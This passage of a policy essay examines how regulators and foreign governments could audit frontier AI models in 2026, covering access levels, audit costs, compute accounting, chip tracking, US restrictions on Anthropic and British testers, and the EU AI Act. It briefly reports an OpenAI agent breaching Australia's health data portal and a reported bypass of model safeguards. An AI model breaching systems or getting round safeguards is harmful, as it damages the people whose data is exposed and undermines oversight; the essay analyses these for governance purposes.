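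Outside regulators often have only "black-box" access to AI models. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats a regulator who arrives after an accident as the typical black-box investigator, who needs the model owner's cooperation to see more. Competition is also making companies more secretive about their data and designs, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026).

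Before release, a company can give testers a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and can switch off the filters around it. Testers with enough time can then find out what the model can do while it can still be fixed. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the bloc's AI Act, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had one week with two Claude models that Anthropic released in 2025. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, so finding no problems is weak evidence that a model is safe.

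Internal records show whether a company does what it has promised. A published policy may require a safety committee to approve every release, but only dated minutes and test results can show that the committee met before the launch and saw the unfavourable results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that auditors with restricted access may be able to judge only what a policy is meant to do, not whether it works.

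Records also matter after an accident. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* dates the OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's health data portal to June 2026. To investigate the breach, Australia could study its own server logs, but OpenAI would presumably hold the agent's instructions and the record of its other actions.

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that determine its answers. With full access to them, inspectors can examine the model's internal activity and retrain it to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. But anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to develop it and strip out its safeguards. Even partial access can give away secrets, because the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and design.

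The company can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting inspectors work through a controlled connection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a more secure arrangement involving Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to require precautions, but a weaker reason to refuse all inspection.

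Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust.

| Assurance | Typical access | Estimated cost | What a company could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Queries to several versions of one model, and a few documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Anything it deliberately conceals |
| Moderate | Some model internals, safety records and staff interviews, over months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
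| High | All models and relevant decisions, over several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment |
| Very high | The same, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Only tricks that the system's designers had not thought of |

In January 2026 they considered limited assurance achievable immediately and expected moderate assurance by the middle of the year. High and very high assurance might be possible in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and so have some interest in a larger market for audits, but they are frank about what current methods cannot do.

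A treaty between rivals would probably need very high assurance, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade", because each side would expect the other to cheat. An audit body that could provide only limited or moderate assurance could find carelessness and some false claims, but a determined company could probably deceive it.

### Counting chips and operations

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and usually several months. Inspectors could keep accounts of this computing, much as nuclear inspectors do for plutonium. Baker and colleagues divide the work into confirming what a company declares and looking for computing it has not declared.

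Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give a formula for the number of calculations that a set of chips has performed:

*operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of that speed in use × seconds*

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. It uses 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

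*100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations*

If the company has declared one training run of 10²⁶ operations, about two-thirds of the site's work is unexplained, and an inspector would have good reason to ask about it. The explanation may well be innocent, because the same chips can also run finished models for customers. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a developer could claim that 80 per cent of a data centre was serving customers when all of it was training one model. In this example, that claim would hide about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer could also present the stages of one large run as several unrelated runs.

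The estimate also depends heavily on the 40 per cent figure. If the inspector knows only that the true figure is between 30 and 50 per cent, the total could be anything from 2.3 × 10²⁶ to 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations. The difference is about 16 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, above which it presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, so the inspector could miss a very large undeclared run.

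Baker and colleagues suggest narrowing the range with power meters and with devices that intercept data passing between chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that attaches a receipt to each result showing how much computation it took. In 2025 engineers had yet to build or stress-test much of this equipment, and rival governments would have to trust whoever made it.

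Even an exact count would not measure what the model can do. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly because of their data and training methods, and either can do more once a developer connects it to other software. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptionally large amounts of computing. Baker and colleagues note that proof that a company stayed below a computing limit does not show that the limit makes anyone safer. The count is more useful for deciding which companies and training runs to examine closely.

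*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as feasible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors would also have to check that the chips were real. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working copies of servers, with labels and serial numbers, after the real ones had gone.

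Inspectors could check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to a trusted server. If a reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. The method works only after the owner has installed and connected the chip, and a smuggler who gained control of the server could fake the result.

Secret data centres are hard to find, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead. That would require sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, and the American government could tell these companies not to share them.

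But the United States needs other governments' permission too. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracking chips through foreign companies may be impractical without agreements with the governments concerned, because it would require access to company records and possibly inspections abroad. A smaller state with large data centres on its territory, such as the United Arab Emirates, therefore has something to bargain with.

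### American control over foreign access

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses chip tracking and other methods for checking AI agreements, but does not cover legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. These problems mattered a great deal in the summer of 2026 to anyone outside the United States who wanted to use or test the leading American models.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. A US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied.

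The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reported that the information came from Amazon and that the White House was worried about Chinese access. If a model is good at breaking into computers and its safeguards have failed, there is a reasonable case for stopping access before investigating.

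Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the same technique probably worked on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not acted against. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers suspected the order was punishment, because the company had refused contract terms that the Pentagon wanted. The published evidence does not establish the motive, and Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security.

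About two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let roughly a hundred American institutions use Anthropic's most capable model, according to *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, a PassBlue opinion essay by former UN official Gabriel Accascina. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). Though not about audits, the order would have stopped a foreign inspector from testing either model, even at Anthropic's offices with the company's full support.

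In the second case, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributes the story to Politico and says that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Britain set up the institute in 2023, and leading companies had voluntarily let it test models before release.

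A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The security argument has some merit, because if a model can find unknown weaknesses in software, operators of American hospitals and power stations would benefit from time to repair them before more people can use it. But it supports only a short delay, not keeping a model from British testers after the American tests and repairs are finished.

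Anthropic appears to have followed the request. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that the model was available only to some American organisations and that the company was working with the government to expand access to partners abroad. But Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, the British government played down the effect and said the institute still worked closely with both companies and with Washington.

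The request fits poorly with American advice to other countries, because Britain had already done what the advice recommends. At the Security Council on 23 September, the day before Politico published its story, Michael Kratsios of the White House urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

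The United States has meanwhile built its own testing system. An executive order of 2 June told security agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary process for developers to submit unreleased models (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, 2026). Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

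Secrecy about hacking tests is understandable, since publishing a test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But secrecy also prevents foreign governments from checking the results. They can either trust the American verdict or run their own tests, which requires access to the models.

### What the companies asked for

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke at the Security Council meeting on 23 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the more specific requests, calling for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger verification and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* adds that he wanted the tests to cover both misuse and loss of control. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the most important decisions "cannot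 be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and called for international cooperation, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Neither speech, as reported in the press, offered international inspectors a right of access.

Companies could gain commercially from some of what they asked for. The PassBlue essay argues that an international evaluation would give them a credential to show customers everywhere and spare them from following different rules in each country. Common tests could also hurt smaller rivals. An audit costing $600,000 hardly matters to Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in 2026, but could be a serious expense for a new company. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of scaring people to get rules that suit it.

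Anthropic also had a newer reason to want clear rules, because the American government had just switched off the company's best products at a few hours' notice. The company said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. An international standard might make sudden orders harder to justify, though the American government could still issue them.

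Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, defended open-source AI at the same meeting. Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) reports his argument that attacks may increasingly come from closed systems, while defenders are more likely to rely on open tools. His company runs a platform for sharing open models, so his position also fits its business.

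A proposal that benefits a company can still be a good one, but companies' conduct is a better guide to how much scrutiny they will accept. Their record so far is mixed. They have let outsiders test unreleased models when no law required it, but often for only a few days. Brundage and colleagues also found that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. A company serious about independent audits could accept auditors it had not chosen, give them 20 business days and let them publish unfavourable findings.

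Companies often reply that they cannot slow down unless their competitors do. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that governments should not accept this, because the race results from the companies' own choices. He is right that a company can allow more testing before any treaty exists. But a developer that waits a month for its auditors may lose customers to one that does not. Common standards would reduce that risk, so Amodei's request makes sense even if Bengio is right.

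### What smaller states can do without permission

A government can buy access to released models like any other customer and publish what it finds. This is cheap and can reveal problems the developer missed, such as safeguards that work in English but fail in Swahili. But such access is fragile. Testers abroad lost Fable 5 along with everybody else because of the June order.

Access to open-weight models is more dependable, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Testers can examine these models internally, remove their safeguards and retrain them, and nobody can withdraw the copies. Some need little equipment. Willison, a software developer, ran a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 on a laptop. The largest need servers with several expensive chips, which most governments could still afford. But tests of open-weight models reveal little about closed ones such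 as Mythos 5.1. The tests also come too late to prevent a release, and the developer cannot recall a model if testers find a dangerous ability.

Governments with large markets can demand more from developers. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission can require documents, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers of these models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

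The Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues suggest what it could mean. For a minor update, evaluators might only need to query the model. A release with much greater abilities might justify access to some of its internals, and an exceptional advance might justify full access. If the Commission adopted something like this, it could set a standard well beyond Europe, because companies may prefer to prepare a model for outside testing only once.

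The EU's market power gives it more leverage over companies than over their host government. If the EU demanded access to a model and the US government forbade it, the developer could obey both only by not selling the model in Europe. European customers would then lose the product, and the Commission would still not have tested it. The Act's reach is also less clear for models that a company uses only internally, which may be its most capable ones.

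Most countries have neither the EU's market nor Britain's staff, so pooling expertise is attractive. In November 2024 the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. In their first joint exercise they tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the scores, which is useful to know before governments base decisions on such tests.

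The network has no right to inspect anyone. The research group LawAI points out, in an article on Germany's planned institute, that the agreement behind the network, the 2024 Seoul Statement of Intent, describes the institutes' work as safety research, testing and guidance. The German government has not yet decided how much its institute will cover beyond cybersecurity. If the institute opens, Germany will have its own testers, but like the British testers, they will need American companies to cooperate voluntarily.

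The PassBlue essay proposes a small testing unit at the UN, which would ask companies for agreements like those they already have with the British and American institutes. The plan would need no treaty and could help countries that cannot afford a testing institute. But the White House asked companies to make even Britain, a close ally, wait its turn. It would probably object more strongly to a UN unit with Chinese or Russian staff.

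### How quickly models change

OpenAI began the limited release of GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 and had released GPT-6 Astra by September. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in about the same time. At one important model every three months, a company would release 40 models in ten years, the time it took to negotiate the torture prevention protocol. The PassBlue essay offers the International Atomic Energy Agency as a more hopeful example because it took only four years to create, from 1953 to 1957. A company would still release 16 models in that time, and states did not agree on the inspection system for the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1971.

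Audits are slow by this measure too. Twenty business days are four weeks, almost a third of a three-month cycle, and the developer may change the model during testing. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that an audit certificate lapse when the company makes an important change, and that automatic monitoring continue between full audits. That would suit AI better than a yearly inspection, but it would require permanent access, which companies and host governments would find harder to accept than a single visit.

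Negotiators could avoid some of the problem by leaving the tests out of the treaty. The treaty could establish who may examine a model, when, and how secrets would be protected, while a technical committee updated the tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly left the details of inspection to a later agreement. Leaving the tests to a committee would give governments another chance to weaken the inspections, but a treaty that specified the tests of 2026 would probably be out of date before it took effect.

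Voluntary testing can start much sooner. Britain had a working institute within months of deciding to create one, and companies gave it models without waiting for a law. Voluntary access can also end quickly, and the institute did not receive Mythos 5.1. Governments that lose access to closed models can still keep their testers in practice on open-weight ones, much as Sweden's seismic experts ran trials long before the test-ban negotiations.
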